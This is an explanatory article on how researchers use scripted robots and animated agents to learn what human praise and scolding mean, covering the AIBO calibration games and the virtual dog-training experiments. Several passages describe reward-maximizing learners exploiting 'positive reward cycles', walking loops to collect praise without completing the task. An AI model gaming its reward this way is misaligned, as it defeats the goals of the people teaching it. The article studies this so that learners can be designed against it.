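# Scripted agents as a way to find out what human feedback means

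## Why fix the agent's behavior in order to study the person

A scripted agent is a robot, animated character or computer program that behaves as an experimenter planned before the session, or follows a fixed rule, and does not learn from the people who watch or teach it. Researchers in robotics and machine learning use scripted agents to study human feedback, such as praise, scolding, corrections, facial expressions and choices between alternatives. Many learning systems depend on this feedback, and their designers have to decide in advance how to interpret it. Researchers can test that interpretation with a scripted agent because they already know which of its actions were right or wrong and can compare them with people's feedback.

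Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent chooses its actions according to a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. After an action it receives a reward, which is a number, and it learns by changing the policy to increase the total reward over time. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) sets out the standard mathematical version, in which later rewards count for somewhat less than immediate ones.

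Ordinarily a programmer writes the rule that sets the reward. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that nobody knows quite how to write that rule for a household robot or a self-driving car. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers instead estimate the reward from people's judgments, usually choices between two outputs, and train the model on the estimate. Much of the usefulness of large language models comes from RLHF.

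### What "good" might mean

Suppose a robot crossing a room steps to the left, and the person watching presses a button marked "good". The person may mean that the step was correct, or that it was mediocre but better than what the robot had been doing a minute earlier. They may think of the press as a reward that the robot should try to collect as often as it can, or they may only want to encourage the robot.

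The robot should respond differently in each case. Suppose it currently steps left one time in ten. If "good" means correct, it should now step left nearly always. If "good" means better than before, it should step left more often but keep trying other steps. If the press is a reward, the robot should look for whatever brings the most presses, which might be pacing back and forth over the same spot. If the press is encouragement, it carries little information about the step, and the robot should not change its policy.

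Researchers have taken all of these readings seriously. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) contains a formal scheme in which a person's rating of a stretch of behavior equals its reward. According to the review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the 2013 algorithm Advise treats feedback as a direct label on the policy. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) read feedback as an advantage, meaning how much better an action is than the agent's average behavior in that situation under its current policy. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal suggested in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* that people may use feedback partly to motivate the agent.

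Reactions that people don't intend as messages are even harder to interpret than button presses, because a button at least has a word printed on it. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* that a smile could mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration.

### Why more data does not settle it

Write *f* for the feedback, *s* for the situation, *a* for the action, *g* for the person's goal and π for the agent's policy. A feedback model is a rule that gives the probability of each possible response:

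P(*f* | *s*, *a*, *g*, π)

The formula includes the policy π because a person may judge a step against what the robot usually does. The person cannot see the policy itself, so their judgment depends on the impression of it they have formed by watching the robot. A learner that receives feedback has to infer the goal *g* from the feedback *f*. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal given the feedback is proportional to P(*f* | *s*, *a*, *g*, π) times the prior probability of that goal. This works if the learner has the right feedback model, but inferring the goal is harder when the model is also unknown.

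A robot at a fork in a corridor can turn left or right. The person wants one of the two, but the robot does not know which. Over a long session, the person responds "good" to 80 percent of the left turns and 20 percent of the right turns. The person seems to want left, but that conclusion depends on how they give feedback. The table combines each of three feedback models with each goal, and its cells give the percentage of left turns and then of right turns that would earn a "good".

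| Feedback model | Goal is left | Goal is right |
|---|---|---|
| Praise: "good" after 80% of correct turns and 20% of wrong ones | 80 / 20 | 20 / 80 |
| Comfort: "good" after 20% of correct turns and 80% of wrong ones | 20 / 80 | 80 / 20 |
| Side habit: "good" after 80% of left turns and 20% of right turns, whatever the goal | 80 / 20 | 80 / 20 |

Four of the six combinations reproduce the data exactly, and in two of those four the person wants right. A learner that began with equal odds on all six therefore ends up at even odds on the goal, where it started. This is an identification problem, and no number of further presses would solve it, because the four combinations give the same probability to every sequence of presses. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives a matching definition for models of preference, calling a model identifiable if unlimited data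 from it would be enough to recover a reward function that leads to the same behavior.

We cannot choose praise over comfort just because praise seems a simpler model of the feedback. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) makes this argument about human behavior in general. It describes a person as a reward function *R* together with a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into behavior. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function. If the pair (*p*, *R*) fits what a person does, so does the pair (−*p*, −*R*), which describes a person who wants the reverse and goes about getting it in reverse. The flipped pair is about as simple as the original, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer either. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because simplicity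 depends on the programming language used to measure it. Giving feedback is a kind of behavior, so the result applies here too. Comfort with the goal on the right is the flipped version of praise with the goal on the left.

Choosing between these explanations requires something from outside the data. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) reaches the same conclusion for a learner that receives signals of unknown meaning. It describes one assumption that earlier work had added, that the signal depends only on whether the action earned a reward, and not on the action or the situation itself. At the fork, this assumption would rule out the side habit but would not distinguish praise from comfort.

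Sometimes the structure of a task helps reveal what a person's signals mean. *The Open Vault Challenge* (Grizou, 2019) presents a vault that a person opens by reacting to yellow and gray digits on a screen, using unmarked buttons whose meaning only the person knows. The software tries every digit the person might have in mind and checks whether the buttons would then have a consistent meaning. A wrong digit is sometimes the same color as the intended one and sometimes not, so under a wrong guess the same button seems to mean yellow in one round and gray in the next. The method needs a short list of possible goals, a task in which wrong guesses produce contradictions, and a person who uses the signals consistently. At the fork, both guesses are equally consistent. And if what a person means by "good" depends on what the robot did earlier, the method's main assumption is false.

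### Fixing the goal and the action

Grizou calls the difficulty a chicken-and-egg problem and notes that in practice designers solve it with a calibration session, in which they tell the user what to do. Experiments with scripted agents use the same approach. The experimenter gives the participant a goal, such as having the robot go right, and scripts the robot to make 50 left turns and 50 right turns. Because the situation, action, policy and assigned goal are all known, only the feedback model is left to estimate, which the experimenter can do by counting the participant's responses.

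If "good" follows 40 of the left turns and 10 of the right turns, the experimenter can rule out praise. Comfort and side habit would both produce this pattern, as the right-hand column of the table shows, so a single assigned goal may not be enough. To separate them, the experimenter needs another group of participants with the goal on the left. In that group, people who comfort will press after right turns, while people with a side habit will still press after left turns.

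Scripting the agent's actions lets the experimenter see enough wrong turns, which a learning agent soon stops making. If people truly press "good" after 80 percent of wrong turns, then 50 independent wrong turns give an estimate with a standard error of about 6 percentage points; five give one of about 18. MacGlashan and colleagues also mention that trainers tend to give less feedback as training goes on, and that this could be because the agent has improved or because the trainer is tired. A learning agent improves while the trainer tires, so the two causes are hard to distinguish. A script can separate them, for instance by making the agent worse late in the session.

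*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that most attempts to model people for this purpose assume that a person's way of acting stays the same over time. Counting feedback and averaging it over a whole session makes the same assumption. If someone praises freely for ten minutes and then falls silent, the average describes neither period.

### Four set-ups

Fully scripted behavior gives the experimenter the most control. Every participant can see the same moves in the same order, the experimenter chooses when mistakes occur, and every move has a known label recording whether it was right, wrong or worth a given reward under the assigned goal. But scripting removes the two-way exchange between teacher and learner. The agent will not improve however well the person teaches it, and a person who notices this may give up or start testing the agent instead of teaching it.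 Learning how people steer an agent that responds to them requires a closed-loop study, in which the agent changes with the feedback.

Scripts also work poorly for conversation, because nobody can write answers in advance to everything a stranger might say. Researchers therefore use the Wizard of Oz set-up, in which a hidden person controls a system that the participant believes is autonomous. Steinfeld, Jenkins and Scassellati, in *The Oz of Wizard*, describe it as controlling the robot's side of the interaction in order to study the human's, and acknowledge that such a study does not measure how a real robot would behave. The set-up has a more awkward drawback for research on feedback, because the operator can see the participant frown and adjust the system's behavior. Riek reviewed 54 Wizard of Oz experiments from 2001 to 2011 and found that 90.7 percent restricted what the operator could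 make the robot do, but only 11 percent restricted what the operator could perceive, and only 3.7 percent reported measuring the operator's errors.

The operator's equipment also affects timing. In *Users and Wizards in Conversations*, Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira (2026) had the same operators run a robot through three different interfaces, and the longest silences came when the operator had only a fixed camera view and an automatic transcript. Training does not remove the problem. *Achieving Interaction Fluidity in a Wizard-of-Oz Robotic System* (2026) describes an earlier system in which a trained operator still caused delays, especially when participants interrupted unexpectedly. By the figures MacGlashan and colleagues use, people usually respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they have in mind, so if a robot stands still for a second while its operator looks for a button, the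 participant can react to the pause itself.

Replayed recordings avoid all this. Participants respond to an agent's past behavior, and the experimenter can work out the value of every move in advance, or show two recordings side by side. But viewers can't influence what a recorded agent does next. Najar and Chetouani distinguish feedback, which concerns past actions, from guidance, which concerns future ones. In a live session, a "good" may be partly guidance. Viewers who know that the agent has already finished have no reason to guide it, so a model estimated from replays may not carry over to live teaching.

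The remaining set-up keeps a working system and adds planted errors, which are mistakes the experimenter deliberately puts into its behavior or output. The participant deals with something close to the real thing, and the experimenter knows when and how each planted error occurs. But the system also makes mistakes of its own, and the experimenter knows much less about those. If a participant scowls at one, the scowl will seem to have no cause.

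Experimenters can also combine the set-ups. In *RFM-HRI* (2026), a hidden operator triggered a hospital cart robot's failures according to a protocol.

### Where the labels come from, and whose goal they describe

A label such as "wrong turn" presupposes a goal, and experimenters can supply one in three ways. The cheapest is to tell participants what to want. In *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, the economist Vernon Smith (1980) wrote that instructions to act as if the stakes were real can be useful, but that the results are more likely to vary with the experimenter, the group of participants and the difficulty of the task.

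Smith preferred payment, a method known as induced value, which he had presented in *Experimental economics* (1976). It requires only that people prefer more money to less when they give up nothing to get it. If an agent's success adds 60 cents to a participant's pay and a lesser success adds 10, the experimenter knows which one the participant would rather see, but not how strongly. The participant may not care six times as much about the 60 cents, so a researcher who wants to match the width of a smile to the size of a reward is assuming more than Smith did. Smith also listed what payment leaves uncontrolled: the effort of thinking and acting, enjoyment of the game, and feelings about what other people receive.

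When experimenters plant an error in an answer, they can label it wrong because they made it wrong. But the participant may not share the standard behind that label. Someone who wanted a short, friendly answer may be quite happy with one that contains a false date.

All three sources therefore label the assigned goal, the one participants are told or paid to want, but the feedback depends on the goal they actually have. Suppose that everyone in an experiment presses "good" after 90 percent of the moves they like and 10 percent of the moves they dislike, but a quarter of them privately want the opposite of what the experimenter assigned, perhaps because they enjoy watching crashes. The group as a whole will press "good" after 70 percent of the correct moves and 30 percent of the wrong ones. The experimenter would conclude that people give rather noisy feedback, even though each person's feedback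 matches their own goal 90 percent of the time.

Examining participants individually helps identify the dissenters, who press "good" after 90 percent of the wrong moves. Yet the experimenter still cannot tell whether such a person rejects the assigned goal or accepts it and offers comfort after mistakes. As at the fork, both explanations predict the same feedback. To distinguish between them, the experimenter needs reason to believe that the participant really adopted the goal and did not merely respond to demand characteristics, the cues from which participants infer what result is expected.

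## A robot dog that made bad moves to learn how its owner scolds

In *Learning to Understand Expressions of Approval and Disapproval through Game-Based Training Tasks* (2009), Austermann and Yamada disguised a calibration session as a set of children's games. AIBO, Sony's robot dog, played them beside a person who believed they were teaching it. The robot could not understand what the person said, but its software had access to the state of the game, so it could make a good or bad move on purpose, record the person's reaction, and store the recording as an example of approval or disapproval. Austermann and Yamada wanted a procedure that people could use at home with a robot they had bought, without a hidden operator.

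### Four games

A projector behind a white screen displayed the board, and AIBO pointed to its choices. The pieces were virtual because the real robot was clumsy. If it had dropped a piece without detecting the mistake, the software would have attached the wrong label to the person's reaction.

In picture matching, AIBO had to choose which picture in a row of six matched a sample. Participants could give it instructions as well as feedback, and the software made it choose correctly more often as the game went on, so it seemed to learn. In Pairs, where a player turns over two cards at a time looking for a match, participants could give only feedback. The same was true in Connect Four, which AIBO played against a computer opponent. The fourth task, dog training, used no screen. Participants taught AIBO spoken commands such as "sit down" while a hidden operator controlled it, so that the researchers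 could compare the games with more ordinary interaction.

Connect Four was the only difficult game, since judging a move requires following both players' strategies. Austermann and Yamada did not combine a difficult game with free instruction, because they could not have predicted which moves would earn approval. In *Learning to Understand Multimodal Commands and Feedback for Human-Robot Interaction*, a doctoral thesis on the same experiments, Austermann (2010) explains how instructions can make the labels wrong. When a robot failed to follow "Put the red stone on the yellow field", people in preliminary trials switched to orders such as "go forward" and "stop". A robot that then reaches the yellow field by its own route has made a good move but disobeyed an order, and the person may well scold it.

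The participants read in their instructions that the robot was learning the games from their teaching. A dummy camera supposedly let the game computer see AIBO's moves. Austermann deceived the participants because people who knew the robot was really learning their vocabulary might speak slowly or keep repeating the same simple sentences.

### Sorting the signals and giving them a meaning

The software learned from the recordings after the sessions, in two stages. The first stage grouped similar signals. For speech, the software compared each utterance with the ones it had already stored and with a free sequence of Japanese speech sounds. If the free sequence fitted clearly better, the utterance became a new entry; otherwise the software used it to refine the closest existing one. It also sorted utterances into two to ten clusters by prosody (pitch, loudness and melody). It classified touches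 by sensor (head or back) and duration.

These groups had no meaning until the second stage, which linked them to approval or disapproval by the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a 1972 model of how animals learn that one event predicts another:

ΔV = αβ(λ − V_all)

Here V is the strength of the link between one signal and approval, and ΔV is how much it changes after a move. The learning rates α and β set how fast V changes. The target λ is 1 if the move was good and 0 if it was bad, and V_all is the sum of V over all the signals the person has just given. The software also linked each signal to disapproval, with λ set to 0 for a good move and 1 for a bad one.

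Suppose that αβ is 0.3 and that a person strokes AIBO's head, and does nothing else, after each of three good moves.

| Good move | Strength before | Change | Strength after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.3 × (1 − 0) = 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.3 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Third | 0.51 | 0.3 × (1 − 0.51) = 0.147 | 0.657 |

After a fourth good move, the person strokes the head and also says "well done" for the first time. The combined strength of the two signals is already 0.657, so each gains only 0.3 × (1 − 0.657), or about 0.10. On its own, "well done" would have gained 0.3. Psychologists call this effect blocking. It helps a robot whose owner always strokes its head but says something different each time, because the reliable signal gains most of the strength.

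To interpret a new reaction, the software looks at everything the person did after the move, adds up the links to approval and the links to disapproval separately, and picks whichever has the larger total. It also counts what the person didn't do. Some participants touched the robot only after good moves, so the absence of a touch became evidence of disapproval.

### How well it worked

Five women and five men took part, all graduate students or employees at Japan's National Institute of Informatics. Austermann and Yamada trained a separate recognizer for each person and tested it on held-back parts of that person's recordings. Using speech, prosody and touch together, the recognizers classified an average of 95.97 percent of reactions correctly. Speech alone gave 83.53 percent, prosody alone 84.27 and touch alone 88.17. The next table breaks down the combined result as percentages of all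 reactions.

| | After a good move | After a bad move |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized as approval | 52.50 | 1.76 |
| Recognized as disapproval | 2.27 | 43.47 |

A recognizer that always output "approval" would have scored about 55 percent. The actual recognizer misclassified roughly 4 percent of the reactions to good moves and roughly 4 percent of the reactions to bad ones.

The journal version of the work gives 90.33 percent. Austermann's thesis reports the same figure for speech and touch combined, without prosody or top-down processing. In top-down processing, the software used the game state during training to help decide which stored utterance a new one belonged to. Adding prosody and top-down processing raised the average to 95.97 percent, but the gain was not statistically significant. Three of the ten participants were already at 100 percent without them.

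The argument for calibrating to each person is that people praised in different ways. On average, a participant had the same favorite positive phrase as only one of the other nine. One person used a single phrase for praise and a single phrase for scolding, while the most varied speaker used 30 for praise and 28 for scolding. Yet each person was fairly predictable, with six favorite phrases of each kind making up about 89 percent of what they said.

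The feedback people give also depends on the robot. In a later experiment in the thesis, 16 employees of the Honda Research Institute taught either AIBO or a child-sized humanoid. Personal responses such as "thank you" made up 53 percent of the verbal feedback to the humanoid and 25 percent of the feedback to AIBO. Participants commented on performance more often when teaching AIBO. An owner who replaced one robot with the other might have to repeat the calibration.

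### Did people believe they were teaching?

The participants rated each task from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree).

| Statement | Picture matching | Pairs | Connect Four | Dog training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot understood my feedback | 4.73 | 4.19 | 3.10 | 4.19 |
| The robot learned through my feedback | 4.64 | 3.19 | 2.55 | 4.46 |
| I could teach it in a natural way | 3.82 | 3.91 | 3.46 | 4.36 |
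| I always knew what instruction or reward to give | 4.00 | 3.91 | 3.10 | 4.09 |

In picture matching, the robot followed a script and understood nothing, yet people rated its understanding half a point higher than in dog training, where a human operator was listening. With ten participants, that difference doesn't show that the script was more convincing than the operator, but the script evidently didn't make the robot seem to understand less. People found dog training the more natural way to teach.

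The robot visibly improved over time in both picture matching and dog training, which probably explains much of its ratings for learning. In Pairs, people thought the robot understood them but were much less sure that it learned.

Connect Four did worst on all four statements. Participants could not easily tell whether a move was good, and the reactions that were supposed to supply clear examples became sparse and tentative, with remarks such as "Is this good?"

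### Feedback recorded in advance

Austermann and Yamada decided against the simpler method of having each owner record some praise and scolding before using the robot, because they had found in an exploratory study that such recordings differ from the feedback people give during interaction. The thesis describes a pilot in which four men directed a remote-controlled AIBO to move colored bricks. In one condition, they chose and recorded their signals beforehand and were told to stick to them. Of the 48 signals they then gave, 23 matched the recording, 18 added something to it and 7 replaced it with something else.

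The restriction also made them respond less often. They reacted to 96 percent of bad actions and 48 percent of good ones when they could respond as they liked, compared with 86 and 38 percent when they were limited to the recorded signals. Four people are too few for a statistical test, and the pilot does not show whether the same word sounds different in a live session. Still, a robot that recognized only the recorded signals would have had trouble with about half of what these people did.

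### Agreement with the game

The labels used to calculate the 95.97 percent came from the robot's log of good and bad moves, so the score measures agreement with the log, which can differ from what a person thought of a move. Someone who misjudges one move in ten and always says what they think will praise some bad moves and scold some good ones, and a recognizer that understood this person perfectly would score only 90 percent.

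Even in an easy game, it can be debatable whether a move is bad. Turning over two unmatched cards in Pairs counts as a bad move, but at the start nobody knows where any card is, and a generous player might not blame the robot for bad luck.

A user's occasional mistakes do little harm during training. Austermann gives the example of a user who misses an error and says "good". At the learning rate used above, "good" gains a link of 0.3 to disapproval. The next two times it follows a good move, the link falls to 0.21 and then to 0.147. Over a long session, if a signal occurs alone, its link to disapproval fluctuates around the share of its uses that follow bad moves. If that share is one in five, the software will still usually read the signal as approval.

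A consistent habit does not cancel out in this way. If someone comforts the robot in a soothing voice after every mistake, the software will classify that voice as disapproval and match the game every time, so we cannot use high accuracy to tell comfort from scolding. The participants' words can help, because the favorite negative expression of eight of the ten was *chigau*, "wrong".

### Doing without the labels

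Other researchers have tried to skip the labeled phase and have the robot learn the task and the signals together. In *Robot Learning Simultaneously a Task and How to Interpret Human Instructions*, Grizou, Lopes and Oudeyer (2013) considered a teacher whose spoken words are unknown to the robot and might be feedback, such as "good", or guidance, such as "go left". In computational tests, the robot could learn both the words and the task, then reuse the words to learn new tasks. Even when it knew some words from the start, adding unknown ones made learning more efficient. Like Grizou's later vault, the method needs a teacher who uses signals consistently.

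In *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019), a robot in a maze detects pointing gestures without knowing which action each one refers to. It works this out using a reward function supplied by a programmer, feedback from a teacher, or both. If it relies on the teacher's feedback alone, it must already understand praise and scolding, which AIBO's games were meant to teach.

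Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, gave up known rewards altogether. Their learner acts, observes a reaction of unknown meaning, and searches for two things at once: a policy, and a decoder that gives every reaction a score between 0 and 1. It looks for the pair that makes the average score under the policy exceed the average score under random action by as much as possible. Suppose the reaction carries information about success and depends on nothing else. The difference then equals

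(success rate of the policy − success rate of random action) × (average score after success − average score after failure)

This product is positive when the policy beats random action and the decoder is right, but also when the policy is worse than random and the decoder is reversed. In AIBO's picture-matching game, random choice succeeds one time in six. A perfect policy with a perfect decoder would score 5/6 × 1, or about 0.83. A policy that always fails, with a fully reversed decoder, would score (−1/6) × (−1), or about 0.17, so the learner would choose correctly. With only two actions, one of them right, both products are 0.5, and the learner faces the same tie between praise and comfort as the robot at the fork. Assuming that random actions usually fail breaks the tie.

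Xie and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, with no human involved. The learner named a digit and received a picture of a one if it was right and a zero if it was wrong, but it was not told which picture meant success. It reached 82.21 percent accuracy, against 85.58 percent for a learner that received the reward directly and 90.62 percent for one trained on the correct answers. Xie and colleagues also proved that grouping the reactions by similarity, as AIBO's first stage did, is not enough in general. In their counterexample, one digit means success and the other nine mean failure, but all ten appear equally often when the learner guesses at random, so it cannot tell from the pictures alone which digit means success.

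The assumption that reactions depend only on success looks doubtful when people scold a robot dog. In the brick-moving pilot, AIBO made clumsy mistakes, misunderstood orders and sometimes lay down. Participants tended to scold it differently from how they had agreed to, especially when it lay down. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* relaxes the assumption with an algorithm that still works when the reaction reveals which action the learner took. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to personalized reactions and tasks with several steps. Its algorithm first learns a decoder by inferring actions from the reactions to them, then uses the decoded rewards to learn a policy. In tests on synthetic and real-world data, the decoder recovered the true rewards accurately. But the method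 assumes that the reward comes only at the end of a task, whereas AIBO's teachers gave an average of 3.43 signals after every move. Handling personalized feedback during a task remains future work.

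## Virtual dogs that test whether praise is a reward or a message

AIBO's software learned to tell approval from disapproval, but a robot also needs a way to use that approval. It could treat "good dog" as a reward to earn as often as possible, or as information that its last move was correct. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked which kind of learner people have in mind when they teach. Participants trained animated dogs on a computer screen. Some of the dogs followed a script and others actually learned, so the experiments also show whether a finding from scripted agents holds when the agent responds to feedback.

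### Two ways to learn from praise

According to the reinforcement hypothesis, people design their feedback for a learner that seeks as much reward as possible over time. Such a learner values an action *a* in situation *s* at time *t* as

Q(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) = *f*ₜ + max over π of E[γ*f*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*f*ₜ₊₂ + …]

Here *f* is the teacher's feedback, from −1 to 1, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later feedback. The maximum over policies π means that Q is calculated as if the learner will act to get the most discounted feedback from then on. The learner takes the action with the highest Q.

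According to the communication hypothesis, people expect the learner to work out what they want. It considers the policies they might be trying to teach and updates the probability of each one after every response:

P(π* | *h*) ∝ P(π*) × P(*f*₁ | *s*₁, *a*₁, π*) × P(*f*₂ | *s*₂, *a*₂, π*) × …

Here π* is a policy the teacher might want, and *h* is the history of moves and feedback. This is Bayes' rule with a feedback model in which reward is more likely after a correct action and punishment after a wrong one. In Ho and colleagues' version, the maximum reward multiplies the odds that an action is correct by about 7.4, the maximum punishment divides them by 7.4, and no feedback leaves them unchanged. The learner takes the action most likely to be correct. Ho and colleagues call this action-signaling.

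Both formulas describe learners, not teachers. They predict what each learner would do with the feedback that people actually give.

### A loop that pays

Each dog started in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid of tiles, and the house was in the top right. A path ran up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles were garden. The assigned goal was to get the dog to the house along the path, which takes four moves: up, up, right, right.

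Suppose a teacher gives +1 for every correct move and −1 for every wrong one, and counts leaving the garden as correct. The dog could then take the following walk.

| Move | Where the dog ends up | Feedback | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Path | +1 | 1 |
| Up | Path, top left corner | +1 | 2 |
| Right | Path, next to the house | +1 | 3 |
| Down | Garden | −1 | 2 |
| Down | Garden | −1 | 1 |
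| Left | Start of the path | +1 | 2 |

The dog is back where it started with a net reward of 2, and it can go around again. This is a positive reward cycle, a sequence of moves that returns to its starting point and earns more reward than punishment. Going straight into the house earns 4 but ends the day.

Whether a reward-maximizing dog circles forever or goes home depends on the discount factor γ. At 0.9, circling is worth about 4.09 and going home about 3.44, so the dog never learns to go home. At 0.5, circling is worth 1.62 and going home 1.88, so it goes home. An action-signaling dog goes home at both values because the teacher has marked each move on the way there as correct.

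A teacher who assumed the dog was maximizing its long-term reward could easily remove the loop. If praise on the path and for leaving the garden fell to 0.25, the dog would lose a point on each lap. Ho and colleagues therefore reasoned that people who teach by reinforcement should avoid such loops, or remove them once they appear.

### Twenty-four dogs, one move each

In Experiment 1a, participants saw 24 different dogs make one move each, which together covered every possible step from every tile. Participants responded on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to "a few delicious treats" (+1). Because every dog was new, nobody could be reacting to a dog's past behavior. Ho and colleagues analyzed 39 people, after losing one to a technical error.

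Feedback for the six moves of the loop added up to +1.20 on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.83 to 1.61). The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people, according to an earlier report of the same experiment, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015).

These sums depend on the assumption that a treat is worth exactly twice as much as praise. To avoid it, the experimenters asked participants which combinations of feedback a dog would prefer to nothing. Thirty-five thought a dog would accept two scoldings if four praises followed, while only 16 thought it would accept a shock for one portion of treats. The experimenters then examined five possible loops. They counted a loop through the garden only if the participant's own answers implied that a dog would like it, and a walk back and forth on the path only if the participant rewarded both steps. On this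 test, 36 of the 39 again produced at least one positive cycle.

Knox and Stone had already encountered such loops in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. They called them "positive circuits" and traced them to a human bias toward giving positive reward. That bias cannot fully explain the loops here, because these participants were no more positive than negative overall, with an average response of −0.03 over all 24 moves. They created loops by rewarding steps along the way.

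Ho and colleagues also sorted participants by the similarity of their responses and found two large groups. Fifteen people followed the action-signaling pattern, rewarding moves toward the house and punishing moves away from it. Another 16 judged each move by the type of tile the dog stepped onto. They rewarded steps onto the path even when the dog was walking away from the house, so it could have earned endless praise by pacing back and forth.

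Rating tiles fits neither hypothesis. Someone who signals whether a move is correct should scold a dog for walking the wrong way, and someone who designs incentives should not reward it for walking back and forth. Most of the 16 had understood the task, since 11 mentioned the house when they described it beforehand. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first, or may have expected the dog to recognize path and garden as types of place. The instructions may also have contributed, because they told participants to keep the dogs on the path and out of the garden, and a dog that takes a step backward along the path is still following them.

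The size of the groups depends on how participants are sorted. In their 2015 report, Ho and colleagues measured similarity differently and put 17 people in each group. They found only one person whose feedback looked designed for a reward maximizer. The evidence against far-sighted reinforcement is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the particular message in the formula, which fewer than half of the participants sent.

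Experiment 1b tested whether people had been confused by a scale that mixed typical reinforcers, such as a shock, with typical messages, such as a scolding. Forty new participants used a scale of shock, tap, rub and biscuit, and another 40 used only degrees of scolding and praise. Positive cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second. The groups' average responses did not differ detectably, so people apparently used a biscuit much as they used "good dog".

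### A dog that improves whatever people do

A teacher might reward small steps at first and stop once the dog has mastered them. One-move dogs cannot reveal this, so in Experiment 2 each participant trained a single dog over several "game days". The dog improved on a fixed schedule regardless of feedback, and every participant saw the same moves. Near the end, after a run of perfect days, it walked the six-step loop.

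| | Experiment 2a | Experiment 2b |
|---|---|---|
| People analyzed | 37 | 41 |
| Chance of a random move on the early days | 100, 100, 45, 10, 10% | 100, 100, 55, 10% |
| Perfect days | 6 and 7 | 5 to 11 |
| Day of the loop | 8 | 12 |
| Average value of the loop | +0.67 | +0.19 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.31 to 1.06 | −0.17 to 0.55 |
| Daily change in feedback for correct steps before the last | −0.034 | −0.047 |
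| Feedback for those steps on the day of the loop | about 0.65 | about 0.43 |

According to the 2015 report, the loop still had a positive value for 24 of 37 people after two perfect days, fewer than before. After seven perfect days, its average value was no longer distinguishable from zero. Ho and colleagues point out that other loops might still have had positive values, and that a teacher who wanted to remove this loop could have made its value clearly negative.

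Praise for correct steps fell slowly, and at the rate in Experiment 2b it would have taken about nine more days to disappear. This somewhat supports the reinforcement hypothesis, because good incentives for a trained dog would include little or no praise along the way. But people may also praise less because they are bored, or because they judge each step against what the dog usually does, as MacGlashan and colleagues proposed.

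Participants kept praising the dog even though they noticed its progress. At the end of each day they rated its ability, and in Experiment 2a these ratings had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability, meaning its programmed chance of making the best move. Their ratings of its improvement since the day before were less accurate, with a correlation of 0.44. Experiment 2b gave similar figures, 0.93 and 0.49. The improvement figure is less certain than the ability figure because the 2015 report gave it as 0.85 for the same 37 people.

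The experiment also depended on participants believing that their feedback mattered. Ho and colleagues asked those in Experiment 2a afterwards how responsive the dog had been. On a five-point scale, no one chose the lowest rating, "not responsive at all", and the average was 3.45. Everyone also rated their own skill at training above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. This is reasonable evidence that the script worked, although neither question was directly about whether participants suspected one. The script also made them look like good trainers, since the dog got better no matter what they did.

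### Dogs that really learn

A script that always ends in success cannot show what people do when their teaching fails. Experiment 3 was a closed-loop study with three versions, each with 180 participants. In 3a the dogs made a random move 20 percent of the time, and in 3b they always followed what they had learned. Version 3c replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy named Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

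Each version used six kinds of learner, two of which were action-signaling. The other four maximized reward, either by trial and error or by planning routes with a map of the grid, and began with either neutral or optimistic expectations. In earlier simulations, a teacher who rewarded only arrival at the house and punished detours had taught all six the task within the ten days. A teacher who marked each move as right or wrong had succeeded mainly with the action-signaling learners.

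Human teachers got results like those of the second simulation. They taught every kind of learner to stay on the path, but only the action-signaling learners reliably finished the task. The reward maximizers tended to walk around collecting praise without going in. In all three versions the action-signaling learners had a clear advantage (p < 0.001), which grew over the ten days. The reward maximizers that planned did worse overall than those that learned by trial and error, apparently because the planners were better at finding the loops.

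People did not adapt to this. In Experiment 3a, reward maximizers and action-signaling dogs received about the same feedback for correct steps along the path (p = 0.86), and the planners got slightly more than the trial-and-error learners. Removing the random moves in Experiment 3b made the dogs' behavior easier to interpret, but people still did not reduce their praise for the maximizers.

The main finding from the scripted agents therefore also held for learners that responded to feedback. The decline in praise appeared less clearly with these learners, as the daily changes in feedback for correct steps along the path show.

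| Learner | Daily change in feedback |
|---|---|
| Scripted dog, two perfect days (2a) | −0.034 |
| Scripted dog, seven perfect days (2b) | −0.047 |
| Learning dog, some random moves (3a) | −0.009 |
| Learning dog, no random moves (3b) | −0.027 |
| Learning child, some random moves (3c) | −0.010 |

The statistical models and response scales differed somewhat, so only large differences are meaningful. Praise fell fastest for the scripted dogs, which became perfect and stayed that way, and slowest for learners that kept making random mistakes. Someone relying on the scripted experiments alone would probably expect real trainers to withdraw praise sooner than they do.

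### Does a loop rule out reinforcement?

The argument from loops assumes that people designing incentives would notice a loop and remove it. They might not, either because they expect the dog to be short-sighted or because they fail to plan ahead themselves.

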